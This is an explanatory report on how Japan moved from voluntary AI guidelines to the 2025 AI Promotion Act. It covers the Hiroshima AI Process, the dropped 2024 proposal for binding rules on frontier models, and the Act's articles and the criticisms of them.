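# Japan's move from voluntary AI guidelines to the 2025 AI Promotion Act

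## How Japan governed AI through guidelines before 2025

Until May 2025, Japan had no statute on AI. Ministries published principles and guidelines that companies could choose whether to follow. The Diet, Japan's parliament, then passed the AI Promotion Act (Act No. 53 of 2025), which commits the government to promoting AI research and use and carries no penalties. On 27 November 2026, an official panel outlined a bill that would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks and would add penalties to the Act, Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The government has not yet submitted the bill to the Diet.

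Soft law means published guidelines and principles that nobody is legally bound to follow. Hard law means legal duties that the state can enforce, usually with penalties. A basic law is a type of Japanese statute that sets out principles, plans and government bodies but leaves concrete duties to other laws. *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data protection, describes the Act as a basic law. Administrative guidance is advice or a request from a Japanese authority that the recipient may lawfully decline. For example, a company breaks no law if it refuses a ministry's request to label its synthetic images.

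Japanese companies often comply with such requests anyway. The usual explanation is reputation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Japanese business culture places a high value on a company's good name, so officials can do a firm real damage by publicly calling it irresponsible. Business customers can also apply pressure, because a single company rarely builds and runs an AI system alone, and a buyer can ask a supplier to show that it follows the official guideline. Caution is another reason. According to *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1* (2021), a report by an expert group at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), some companies feared that they would have to treat any official list as a "de facto obligation", even if it was labeled non-binding.

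This evidence is testimony and inference, and it doesn't include a count of which companies complied. The same expert group also worried about the opposite problem, that companies would have too little reason to adopt a voluntary guideline. It suggested giving firms that respect the AI principles extra points in government procurement, and for monitoring it suggested little more than a survey. Developers whose customers are mostly outside Japan presumably also care less about their reputation there.

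### From principles to guidelines

Japan's policy of governing AI through guidelines began in April 2016, when it proposed principles for AI research and development to the other G7 countries. Its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) published guidelines on the subject in 2017. Later guidelines are based on the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, published in March 2019. A council of academics and business people drew up the principles, and its vice-chair came from Keidanren, Japan's main business federation.

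The council started from three values (human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability) and derived seven principles from them: human-centricity, education, privacy, security, fair competition, fairness with accountability and transparency, and innovation. It addressed these to society at large and especially to legislators and government agencies. Developers and businesses were to write their own, more specific principles. The council declined to define AI strictly and applied its principles to "highly complex information systems in general". It also called on the government to remove obstacles to AI through regulatory reform, so the 2025 Act's aim of promoting AI was already present in 2019.

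Two years later the METI expert group considered whether Japan needed hard law as well. Its members came from universities, law firms, consumer organisations and companies such as NTT Data, Panasonic and Microsoft Japan. The group reasoned that legislators struggle to keep up with AI and that detailed rules can hold back innovation, so the state should set goals and let companies decide how to meet them. The 2019 principles already supplied the goals. But a goal such as fairness does not specify what an engineer should do, and companies that had tried to turn the principles into in-house rules reported that they needed something between the two. The group proposed a non-binding guideline to fill the gap.

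The METI study group judged binding requirements across all sectors "unnecessary at the moment", partly because harm depends on how a technology is used. Face recognition that unlocks a phone protects its owner, who can switch it off, while the same technology in cameras all over a city watches people who never agreed to it. A rule aimed at the technology would restrict both uses. For cars and health care, the group preferred to leave rule-making to the authorities that already regulate those sectors and have established ideas of safety. It also cited another METI study group's argument that if a company has done its best and an unpredictable system still causes harm, a sanction cannot make the company take more care and may only discourage it from research.

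METI's expert group concluded that binding cross-sector rules were unnecessary, but its evidence looks weaker than that conclusion. It relied on the opinions of industry and on a government handbook meant to improve consumers' understanding of AI. For the industry view, it drew heavily on what companies and trade associations had told the European Commission in 2020. None of them favoured binding rules on every AI application, but many accepted in theory that high-risk uses might need regulation. The group itself conceded that the handbook would not be enough, since even better-informed consumers depend on companies for information. By "AI" it also meant mainly the narrow machine-learning systems of the day, sixteen months before ChatGPT appeared. The group did qualify its conclusion, recommending soft law "at least at this moment" and with exceptions for some specific areas.

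Japan responded to generative AI by rewriting its guidelines, but kept its voluntary approach. In May 2023 the AI Strategy Council, a panel of experts advising the government, called for a review of the existing guidelines. According to METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver 1.0 Compiled* (2024), METI and MIC then merged three of them: MIC's 2017 research guidelines, its 2019 guidelines on using AI, and METI's 2022 governance guidelines. The ministries took public comments for a month and published the AI Guidelines for Business on 19 April 2024.

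The guidelines keep to soft law for the reasons the expert group gave in 2021. According to the later version 1.1, from MIC, rules that spell out detailed obligations "might inhibit innovations", and lawmaking lags behind the technology.

The ministries wrote for three kinds of business. AI developers train models, AI providers build models into systems and services, and AI business users apply those systems in their work. Private users and those who only supply data fall outside. What the ministries ask of each, going by MIC and METI's *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.0”* (2024), is easiest to see in an invented case, a tool that ranks job applicants:

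- The developer of the underlying model should collect its training data lawfully, check data and algorithms for bias, keep records that allow later verification, and warn the provider that the quality of the output may change in use.
- The provider that turns the model into a recruitment product should stay within the uses that the developer intended, document how the system reaches its results, keep monitoring for bias, and check periodically that customers use the product for proper purposes.
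- The employer should follow the provider's instructions, avoid entering personal data improperly, have a human make the judgment about any individual applicant, and tell those affected that AI output played a part.

Ten principles apply to all three. Seven concern each company's own conduct (human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability), while companies are expected to pursue the other three, education, fair competition and innovation, together with society. Businesses that handle the most advanced systems should also observe twelve items from the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. The advice is proportionate to risk, so a small firm with a harmless application can do much less than a model developer.

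In 2021 companies warned METI against a guideline that works as a checklist, because they would feel obliged to tick every box. The appendix to the 2024 guidelines nevertheless includes a checklist. The ministries describe the guidelines as a "living document" and have revised them since, most recently in MIC and METI's *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2”* (2026).

### Existing statutes as the binding part

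Japan's AI guidelines were always meant to work alongside binding law. The *APAC AI Monitor Series*, a survey by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the Japanese approach before the Act as traditional laws complemented by non-binding guidelines. In the 2024 guidelines, the ministries remind businesses to observe the constitution, intellectual property law, the Act on the Protection of Personal Information and the laws of their own sector.

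These statutes restrain AI companies to different degrees. Criminal law applies in full. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that people have been arrested or found guilty for using generative AI to create ransomware or distribute obscene images. Copyright law is much more permissive. Since 2018 the Copyright Act has let developers use protected works for AI development without permission, unless the purpose is to enjoy the works as such. Rights holders cannot opt out, even when the use is commercial, whereas a similar exception in European Union law lets them do so. Data protection law falls between criminal and copyright law in strictness. As of mid-2025, a business needed consent to acquire sensitive data, such as a medical history, or to pass personal data to third parties, and the government was planning to relax both requirements for statistical use in AI development.

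METI's own expert group identified civil liability as the weakness. A victim normally has to show negligence, which is hard when it is unclear whose negligence caused an AI system to fail. The Product Liability Act eases the burden of proof but covers only some cases, and neither kind of claim helps if the provider cannot pay.

These statutes each deal with a particular act, kind of data or regulated product. None imposes a general duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. The 2021 report was written before general-purpose models were widespread, when there was little reason to consider this gap. Japan later took up the subject abroad, again in voluntary form.

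### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023. In their communiqué from the Hiroshima summit in May, the G7 leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI and named governance, copyright and transparency among its possible topics. According to the G7 (2023) record of their online meeting on 7 September, the ministers endorsed a review of risks and opportunities by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies. On 30 October the leaders welcomed a set of guiding principles and a more detailed code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, and in their G7 (2023) statement they called on developers to commit to the code. In December the G7 brought this work together in the *Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework*.

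The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions. Under action 1, developers should test their systems before release and at several points afterwards, using both their own staff and independent testers. They should look for risks including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Under action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, covering the safety evaluations, known limitations and results of red-teaming (tests in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave). Under action 4, they should share information about incidents and dangerous capabilities with other developers, governments and researchers.

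That list is fairly demanding, and it includes much of what the 2026 outline later covered. But the code is "voluntary guidance", many of its actions carry the words "where appropriate", and each country may apply it in its own way. The G7 governments asked developers to follow it "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", so they did not present it as a permanent substitute for law.

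Nobody could yet tell whether developers were following the G7's Hiroshima Process code. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD for a way to monitor it, according to the British government's page *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). On 7 February 2025, the OECD launched a questionnaire in which companies describe their practices, and it publishes their answers. The first batch came from 19 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies, as the OECD announced that April in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The first round eventually brought 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

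A simpler version followed on 28 May 2026, and more than fifty organisations promised to use it, according to the OECD (2026). By the end of November, the OECD had listed 35 new reports. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Rakuten and a Korean preparatory school had all reported for a second time. The Japanese developers SoftBank and Preferred Networks had not, although both had reported in April 2025 and pledged to do so again. Meta, xAI and Chinese developers do not appear in either round.

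A company faces no consequences for never reporting to the OECD and only minor ones for stopping. The OECD expects a report every twelve months. Under the rules in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, it may remove an organisation from a web page that displays participants' names and logos if the organisation misses the deadline, gives inaccurate information or acts against its own report. The rules mention no other sanction. The OECD checks that a company has answered every question but does not verify the answers, so an inaccurate report would probably be discovered only if someone outside noticed. Research that uses the reports has the same limit. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) analysed submissions from 20 organisations and so relied on what they chose to say about themselves.

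### The AI Safety Institute

Japan created a body that can examine AI models directly. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) opened in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency, according to a timeline by the Washington think tank CSIS (2025). *Japan's AI Governance* (2026), a guide for foreign companies, lists the institute's tasks as safety research, evaluation, standards and international coordination. The evaluation work includes safety assessments of AI models, according to *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, and the November 2026 outline for revising the AI law would enlarge the institute's role.

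AISI was founded without regulatory powers of its own. It could publish methods and test models, but it could not order a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. In the year it opened, lawmakers proposed binding rules for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), but the government did not adopt them.

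## The binding rules for frontier models proposed in 2024, and why they were dropped

The proposal to bind AI developers by law came from the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). In February 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, the party set up a project team on AI under the lawmaker Masaaki Taira. A March draft of the team's *AI White Paper* (AIホワイトペーパー, 2023) argued that foundation models, large models that users can adapt to many tasks, had changed the assumptions behind Japan's reliance on guidelines. The leading models were mostly Western and crossed borders easily. The team expected that the risks of a framework wholly unlike those of Europe and the United States would eventually outweigh the benefits.

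The LDP team asked the government to consider measures, including legislation, against serious human rights violations, threats to national security and interference in democratic processes. It proposed no specific duties and wanted to keep guidelines alongside any binding law.

### The draft law of February 2024

On 16 February 2024, five members of the team's working group (four practising lawyers and a law professor) went further and presented an outline of a "Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI" (責任あるAI推進基本法). Their slide deck was titled *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* ("Draft on legal governance for promoting responsible AI"; Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues, 2024). Despite its name, the proposal was more than a basic law in the usual Japanese sense, because it contained concrete duties for companies.

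The working group's main argument was that without binding rules, the government could lack information it needed about frontier models. It noted that the EU, the United States and China were all moving towards such rules, and described two scenarios in which Japan alone had none. In the first, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process offers a frontier model in Japan, and the government cannot assess the risk because it knows nothing about the model's training data or security. In the second, an American or European model causes trouble, its developer responds first to the regulators that can compel it to, and the Japanese government learns less, and later. The group concluded that voluntary disclosure might work well enough in normal times but fail in an emergency.

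Under the draft, the state would designate the developers of foundation models above a certain scale and with certain purposes. The working group had not settled the criteria for designation. It mentioned several possible measures, including parameter counts, training data and whether a model was general-purpose, and asked whether companies should have to notify the state first. It also had not decided whether the law should apply only to models used in services offered in Japan.

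Designated developers would then have to put seven kinds of safeguard in place. The working group took these from the voluntary commitments that fifteen companies had made to the US government in 2023, and compared the two lists item by item:

| US voluntary commitment | Duty in the Japanese draft |
|---|---|
| Test models internally and externally for misuse, societal and national security risks | Carry out in-house and outside safety tests of AI in especially high-risk areas |
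| Work toward sharing risk information with companies and governments | Share risk information with companies and the government |
| Invest in security for unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | The same |
| Encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities | The same |
| Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | Adopt a way to notify users that generative AI is in use |
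| Publish capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | Publish capabilities and limitations |
| Prioritise research on societal risks | Promote research on societal risks |
| Develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges | None |

Most of the largest American developers had therefore already promised to meet these duties, but the proposal added enforcement. The law would state the duties in general terms, and companies or industry bodies would write the detailed standards, much as European standards bodies do for EU product law. Developers would report regularly on their compliance to the state or to a third party such as AISI. The state would review the reports, could consult interested parties, and would publish its findings. It could demand corrections, and after a breach or an incident it could require further information or inspect a developer's premises. The outline gave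 the state no power to block a model's release.

The working group was less clear about penalties. One slide lists fines and criminal penalties for breaching the reporting duty or disobeying official orders. These would be indirect penalties, which punish disobedience to an official demand and not the underlying conduct. The summary slide lists them for breaches of "duties" in general. Under the narrower wording, for example, a developer that skipped outside testing and honestly reported doing so would not be penalized unless it disobeyed an order to correct the failure. The group left the size of the fines for later.

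The governing LDP backed the idea in principle two months later. Its *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024), published on 11 April, kept voluntary compliance with guidelines as the basis of Japanese policy, but asked the government to create a "minimum necessary" legal framework for AI models that pose extremely great risks. It appended the working group's draft outline, which was never a government bill, and told the government to study further which models and duties the law should cover.

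### From the draft to a study group

In May 2024 the government's AI strategy team compiled a paper on its approach to AI legislation. In July the government created a study group (AI制度研究会) under the AI Strategy Council to consider, among other things, whether Japan needed an AI law. The two bodies held their first joint meeting on 2 August. Yutaka Matsuo, a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo, chaired both.

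The two panels' interim report, *中間とりまとめ* (2025), lists the study group's fourteen members, including the head of AISI, several academics and lawyers, an official of a consumer organisation, and people from Fujitsu, the telecoms company NTT, a software industry association and Keidanren. Tonomura and Ikegai, who had helped write the LDP draft, were also members. Okada, who had worked on the draft with them, sat on the AI Strategy Council. The published minutes don't attribute members' remarks, so it is impossible to tell whether any of the three defended their proposal.

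In August and September the study group heard from fifteen people and organisations. They included Google, Microsoft and Meta, as well as the Japanese developers Preferred Networks, ABEJA and NTT. The group also heard from academics, a lawyer and users of AI, including a bank, a delivery company and the city of Kobe. OpenAI, Anthropic and organisations of artists or publishers were not among the fifteen. After 12 September the group did not meet again until 26 December, when it discussed a draft report.

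By then officials had chosen the type of law. In November 2024 the Cabinet Office explained its planned bill to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which vets government legislation. According to the office's briefing paper, *内閣法制局御説明資料* (2024), the bill would set principles, require a national strategy and create a headquarters under the prime minister. Officials modelled it on a 2014 law that promotes medical research. The bill would not designate developers or impose penalties. The government would draw up a guideline and ask companies to follow it.

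### What the interim report recommended

The panels' interim report, published on 4 February 2025, described low use of AI in Japan and low trust in it. According to a government white paper cited in the report, 9.1% of individuals in Japan used generative AI, compared with 56.3% in China and 46.3% in the United States. Among companies, 46.8% used it at work, compared with 84.7% in the United States. In its outline of the eventual bill, the Cabinet Office ranked Japan twelfth in the world for private AI investment in 2023, with about $0.7 billion, roughly a hundredth of the American figure.

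The figures on trust came mainly from a survey by the accounting firm KPMG of about 17,000 people in seventeen countries. Only 13% of Japanese respondents thought that existing rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country, and 77% thought that AI needed regulation. In a separate survey of 4,000 people in Japan, 66% wanted the government to strengthen legal measures against AI misuse and AI crime.

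The government treated these numbers mostly as an obstacle to adoption, though they could also be read as a case for binding rules. In its November briefing, the Cabinet Office cited a newspaper poll in which about 80% of people who had used AI felt more hope than anxiety, while about 70% of people who had never used it felt more anxiety than hope. It concluded that Japan had to relieve public anxiety if it wanted more people to use AI. The poll can't show whether using AI makes people less anxious, since people who already feel relaxed about AI are presumably more likely to try it. Even if anxiety does hold back use, that isn't a reason to prefer a law without penalties to one with them.

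The binding rules were dropped because the panels recommended, in their interim report, limiting legal regulation to problems that companies' voluntary efforts cannot be expected to solve. The panels accepted that penalties make rules more effective, but argued that Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that a new regulation could make them overly cautious about research and services. They added that even a law without penalties can influence companies by stating their responsibilities.

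This reasoning fits Japanese firms better than it fits the developers of frontier models. The panels noted that foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan, and they wanted any future rules to cover those companies too. JEITA, the electronics industry association, objected in its comments on the draft that the character of Japanese companies should not be the starting point when so many of the systems come from abroad.

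The panels recommended no separate regime for the most capable models. They said ministries should handle risks to life, risks that spread across connected systems, and threats to national security under existing laws and guidelines, and the government should consider new rules if those proved inadequate. The relevant ministries should "further consider" what was needed on weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. The panels also doubted that size was a good test for singling out models. EU law places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, but the panels observed that smaller models were also becoming highly capable. That is a sound objection to a fixed threshold, but a weaker one to the LDP draft, which had not specified a test.

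In a table in the interim report, the panels listed the main risks of AI and the existing statutes that apply to each, such as the penal code for deepfake fraud and vehicle safety law for self-driving cars. They wrote "none" beside the possibility that humans lose control of artificial general intelligence. The draft version also listed no statute for harmful interactions between people and AI, and JEITA suggested that any new law should concentrate on these two gaps. After a member of the public proposed it, the government added the Basic Act on Suicide Countermeasures to the entry for harmful interactions, but the entry for loss of control remained "none".

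The panels did address part of the LDP group's concern about information. They recommended a legal basis for asking companies, including foreign ones, to cooperate with government inquiries. They also wanted the government to investigate serious incidents and collect safety information on widely used models. They proposed no penalty for companies that refused to cooperate.

### The consultation

The government accepted comments on the draft report from 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025 and received 4,557. According to the secretariat's summary, *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025), 1,868 individuals sent 4,217 of them and 38 organisations sent the other 340.

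Many individuals said that existing laws and guidelines were not enough and asked for regulation with penalties. Their main worries were copyright, deepfakes and false information. They wanted developers to disclose their training data and the people whose work trains AI to have a place in the discussion. The rules they wanted were largely different from those in the LDP draft, which dealt with testing and oversight of a few powerful models.

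The organisations mostly worried about excessive investigations, certification and disclosure. Microsoft strongly endorsed soft law, and Google supported building on existing statutes. Amazon wanted the government to request only the minimum information needed for a specific risk. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, opposed penalties because they could discourage research, though it accepted that companies should have some duties.

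Businesses were divided, however. SoftBank warned that some foreign companies might weigh the risk of penalties against their profits, operate in legal grey areas and push out domestic rivals. It asked for the same rules for everyone. The Recording Industry Association of Japan wanted developers to keep records of the works they train on, and the newspaper publishers' association wanted mandatory disclosure of training data.

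The government added some details in response, including examples of what its future guideline might cover. It answered most comments by saying it would note them for later policy. At the final meeting on 4 February, the secretariat told the panels that the revisions did not change the substance, according to the minutes (*議事要旨*, 2025).

### Why the binding rules fell away

The interim report doesn't explain why the panels passed over the LDP draft. The panels gave general reasons for limiting regulation, two of which are clearly documented. One was the fear of slowing innovation in a country that already lagged. When the panels presented their draft report on 26 December, Matsuo called for avoiding "excessive regulation" that would hinder innovation, according to the minutes (*議事要旨*, 2024). The other was that Japan could rely on existing law. That argument is reasonable for medical devices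 and cars, but it doesn't explain the decision on frontier models, where the panels' own table had a gap.

The evidence that industry influenced the decision is indirect but fairly strong. Companies and their associations had several seats in the study group, supplied most of the witnesses, and spoke before the Cabinet Office wrote its November briefing. At the December meeting, one member praised the draft report for its "sufficient consideration" of business activity and urged the government to listen to the business world when it wrote the law. In February a member declared support on behalf of business. These remarks show that industry liked the result, but officials might have made the same choice without its influence, especially since the LDP itself had wanted voluntary compliance to remain the norm.

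The change of prime minister explains less. Shigeru Ishiba replaced Fumio Kishida in October 2024, midway through the process, but both led the LDP. Taira, who had chaired the party's AI team, became digital minister and told the February meeting that the aim of making Japan the most "AI-friendly" country remained unshakeable. The governing coalition did lose its lower-house majority that October, which may have made an uncontroversial bill more attractive, though none of the official papers mentions this.

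Donald Trump's return to the White House came too late to be the original reason the binding rules were dropped. He revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, at least seven weeks after the Cabinet Office had described a bill without penalties. Officials may have anticipated the change, since the American election took place in the same month as their briefing, but nothing in the briefing suggests that they did. The revocation did weaken the case for returning to the LDP draft, which had argued that Japan risked being the only major power without binding rules and had cited the American order as an example of such rules.

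## What the 2025 Act provides, and the charge that it is too weak

The cabinet submitted its bill to the lower house on 28 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence-Related Technologies*. The lower house passed it on 24 April and the upper house on 28 May. The bill had opposition support, which the governing coalition by then needed in the lower house. In the upper house, the Constitutional Democratic Party, the Japan Innovation Party and the Democratic Party for the People joined the LDP and its coalition partner Komeito in backing it, according to The Japan News' *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025). The first seventeen articles took effect on 4 June. The chapters on the AI Basic Plan and the AI Strategy Headquarters followed on 1 September, when the Act came fully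 into force, according to the Cabinet Office.

The cabinet committee of each house also adopted a supplementary resolution, a list of requests to the government that has political weight but no legal force. Many of the requests are about promoting AI, such as supporting Japanese-language models and investing more in research and training. Both committees asked for research on AI alignment, which means making AI behave in line with human ethics, values and purposes. They also asked the government not to burden companies with excessive demands for information. The upper house committee added several concerns, including job losses and waste heat from data centres.

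A few of the requests dealt with enforcement and showed that the committees of both houses doubted from the start that guidance alone would always be enough. The lower house committee asked the government to study effective measures against businesses that ignore its guidance on matters that could pose serious risks. A month later, the upper house committee made a similar request that was not limited to serious risks and that included foreign businesses. Both committees also asked the government to consider regulation, stricter for greater risks, if new dangers appeared that existing laws and guidelines could not handle.

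### What the 28 articles contain

The official English text is Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025). Article 2 defines AI-related technology as technology that artificially replaces the human intellectual abilities of cognition, inference and judgment, together with technology for the information systems that use it. In a January 2025 paper for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the Cabinet Office said it had adapted the definition from statutes on self-driving vehicles and smart farming. The first half of the definition covers techniques such as machine learning, and the second is broad enough to include chips that speed up training and watermarks that identify AI-generated content. Officials mainly had general-purpose AI in mind, but the Act sets no threshold of capability or computing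 power and has no separate category for frontier models.

Article 3 sets out the Act's principles. Japan should keep its own ability to develop AI, make its AI industry more competitive and take a leading role in international cooperation. The government must also take measures such as ensuring transparency, because people can use AI to commit crimes, leak personal data or infringe copyright.

Articles 4 to 9 give everyone a role. Research institutes and citizens should "endeavor" to cooperate with government measures, and citizens should also deepen their understanding of AI and interest in it. Nobody can enforce a duty to be interested in AI, and provisions like this are common in basic laws. The wording for businesses is stronger. Under Article 7, anyone who develops, provides or uses AI commercially, or intends to, "must cooperate" with national and local government measures.

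The Act doesn't specify what this cooperation involves. The Cabinet Office justified the stronger wording by pointing to businesses' role in bringing research into everyday use, and did not mention investigations. Kyodo News' *Japan's 1st law to promote safe AI use, development enacted* (2025) nevertheless described the law as allowing the government to require cooperation in investigations into misuse. That reading is reasonable because the Act provides for such investigations, but it attaches no consequence to a refusal to cooperate.

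Much of the rest of the Act is about promoting AI. Articles 10 to 12 commit the government to funding its AI policies (the Act contains no budget figures), supporting research from basic science to practical products, and giving researchers and companies shared access to computing facilities and datasets. For example, the Cabinet Office suggested that the state could release its large stock of good Japanese-language data so that models trained on it would write more natural Japanese. Articles 14, 15 and 17 cover specialist staff, public education and international cooperation.

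Article 13 is one of two articles that deal with risk more directly. It requires the government to draw up guidelines in line with the purpose of international norms, by which the Cabinet Office meant mainly the Hiroshima AI Process. Officials concluded that guidelines without legal force were sufficient, because the international norms did not require governments to compel anyone.

Article 16 is the Act's main instrument for dealing with harm. It requires the government to collect information on AI trends in Japan and abroad. The government must also analyse cases in which someone has infringed people's rights by developing or using AI for wrongful purposes or in inappropriate ways, and consider how to respond. It then gives guidance, advice or information to businesses, researchers and others, or takes "other necessary measures". The article does not give it the power to search premises,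 seize documents or suspend a service.

The remaining articles organise the government. Under Article 18, the cabinet adopts an AI Basic Plan that sets out its general policy and the measures it will take. Articles 19 to 28 create the AI Strategy Headquarters, which drafts the plan and coordinates the ministries. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and a minister for AI strategy serve as deputies, and all other ministers are members. The Cabinet Office wanted a new body because existing councils for science and for digital policy each covered only part of the subject.

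The headquarters can request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and other public bodies. It can also ask anyone else for cooperation when it finds this "particularly necessary". The Cabinet Office intended this second provision for consulting outside experts rather than as a power over companies, and took the wording from earlier laws on intellectual property and ocean policy.

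Supplementary Article 2 requires the government to review how the Act is working, taking account of international trends and social and economic changes, and to act on the results if necessary. It sets no deadline for the review. In January, the Cabinet Office had described a clause that would have required the government to consider new measures, including legislation, once hidden risks emerged or seemed likely to emerge. The final clause allows a review even if no new risk has appeared, but it no longer mentions legislation or expected risks.

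### A chatbot provider that ignores the government

Suppose that a foreign company with no office in Japan runs a companion chatbot, and that the chatbot encourages several Japanese users to harm themselves. The government writes to the company and gets no answer. Under the Act, events could go as follows:

1. Officials first have to find out about the harm. Companies have no duty under the Act to report incidents, so the government depends on users, doctors, the police or the press.
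2. Officials can start an inquiry under Article 16. The company might deny that it did anything "inappropriate", but the article also covers other research that is useful for AI policy, so this denial probably wouldn't prevent an inquiry.
3. They can send the company questions. Article 7 contains no exemption for foreign providers, so the company is probably breaching its duty to cooperate if it stays silent. The government can't fine it, order it to answer or inspect its offices.
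4. They can investigate without the company's help. AISI could test the public version of the chatbot, and users could hand over their conversations. Officials would still not see the company's internal safety tests, or its records of similar cases.
5. They can advise the company to change the chatbot, for instance by adding age checks or directing distressed users to a crisis line. This is administrative guidance, which the company may decline.
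6. They can warn the public.

The strongest step the government can take under the Act is a warning. It can't use the Act to block the chatbot or make app stores remove it. Victims could still sue the company, and the police could investigate a suspected crime, but both were already possible before the Act.

It is less clear whether the government may name the company. On 20 January 2025, officials told Jiji Press that the bill would contain no penalties or improvement orders, but would let the government publish the names of businesses in malicious cases, such as crimes or human rights violations that existing laws could not deal with. After the vote in May, The Japan News reported that the law authorised the government to disclose such names.

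None of the Act's 28 articles mentions publicly naming anyone. To do so, the government would have to rely on the end of Article 16, which covers providing information and taking "other necessary measures". The Cabinet Office expected this wording to cover public alerts about cases that could violate people's rights. An alert about a dangerous chatbot would be nearly useless if it didn't identify the chatbot, so the government can probably name the service to protect users. Naming a company simply to punish its silence would be harder to justify. A foreign provider with few Japanese customers might not lose much from the publicity, although a warning could persuade some users to leave.

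### The criticisms and the government's answers

The most common complaint is that the Act has no penalties, which many members of the public had asked for in the consultation. More specifically, the chatbot example suggests that a company can break its legal duty to cooperate without losing anything. Both Diet committees had noticed this problem, so they asked for effective measures against companies that ignore guidance.

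The government answers that other laws already contain penalties. The Cabinet Office's outline of the bill presented the Act as an addition to the penal code and industry-specific laws. *Japan passes innovation focused AI governance bill*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, likewise describes the Act as relying on current laws and business cooperation. This is a good answer when someone uses AI to commit fraud, since the police can arrest fraudsters whatever tools they used. It is less convincing when officials don't yet know whether anyone has broken a law and the only company that could tell them refuses to. The LDP's working group had based its 2024 proposal largely on that situation.

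The Cabinet Office's point about international norms shows that a voluntary approach is compatible with Japan's commitments, but it isn't evidence that the approach works.

Another criticism, which is partly right, is that the government can act only after someone has suffered harm. The analysis of harmful cases under Article 16 starts from an infringement of people's rights, and the Cabinet Office described it as an investigation into a case that has already occurred. The upper house committee therefore asked the government to gather information quickly from businesses and users, and to build a system for detecting accidents and signs that one might happen.

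This criticism goes too far when applied to the whole Act. The guidelines under Article 13 apply before any harm occurs, and the government can study trends in AI at any time. The Cabinet Office also expected its public alerts to cover cases that might violate rights. But the Act does not require a company to test a model, or to tell the government about its dangers, before releasing it.

This matters most for frontier models. Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo reviewed Japan's policy in the journal *Risk Sciences*. According to KeAi Publishing's summary, *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it* (2026), they cautioned that voluntary compliance gives weak protection against rare, high-impact events. One reason is presumably that a company's reputation depends mostly on what the public has seen it do. A developer can neglect the risk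 of a catastrophe for years without any visible failure for officials or customers to criticise.

The government essentially replied to such concerns that it could add rules later. The committees agreed, but asked it to consider regulation once a new risk had actually appeared. Waiting until then may be acceptable for something like deepfakes, where the first cases are terrible for the victims but leave time to protect other people. It would be a poor safeguard against a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, since the first case could itself be the disaster. The January version of the review clause, which covered risks that were only expected, suited this kind of danger better than the version the Diet passed.

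Artists, publishers and other rights holders have a separate complaint. The Act lists copyright infringement among the harms of AI but gives creators no new rights. It doesn't require developers to obtain their consent, pay them or provide the records and disclosure that the recording industry and newspaper publishers had asked for in the consultation.

The Cabinet Office treated some practices as improper, such as a developer knowingly training a model on a pirate website without taking steps to stop the model from producing close imitations of existing works. It also suggested telling those concerned how developers had collected their data. But the Act leaves such matters to guidelines and existing copyright law. Both committees asked the government to consider further legislation on intellectual property if necessary, and the upper house committee also asked the government to take particular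 care to protect rights holders.

### The case for a law without penalties

Supporters of the Act can argue that its critics have misjudged Japan's main problem. The Cabinet Office wanted Japan to become the easiest country in which to develop and use AI, with a legal system that others could copy. Wang and Yokoyama explain that this aim seemed urgent because Japan has an ageing population and too few workers in farming, nursing, construction, retail and logistics. Many companies also depend on old computer systems whose maintenance engineers will soon retire. If AI can do some of this work, Japan is worse off each time a cautious company abandons a useful application.

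Wang and Yokoyama also accept the usual argument that voluntary rules work in Japan because companies care about their reputations, and they add that ministries coordinate closely with organised business. This is a strong argument against heavy penalties for a domestic bank or retailer that uses AI, but a weaker one for exempting foreign developers from them.

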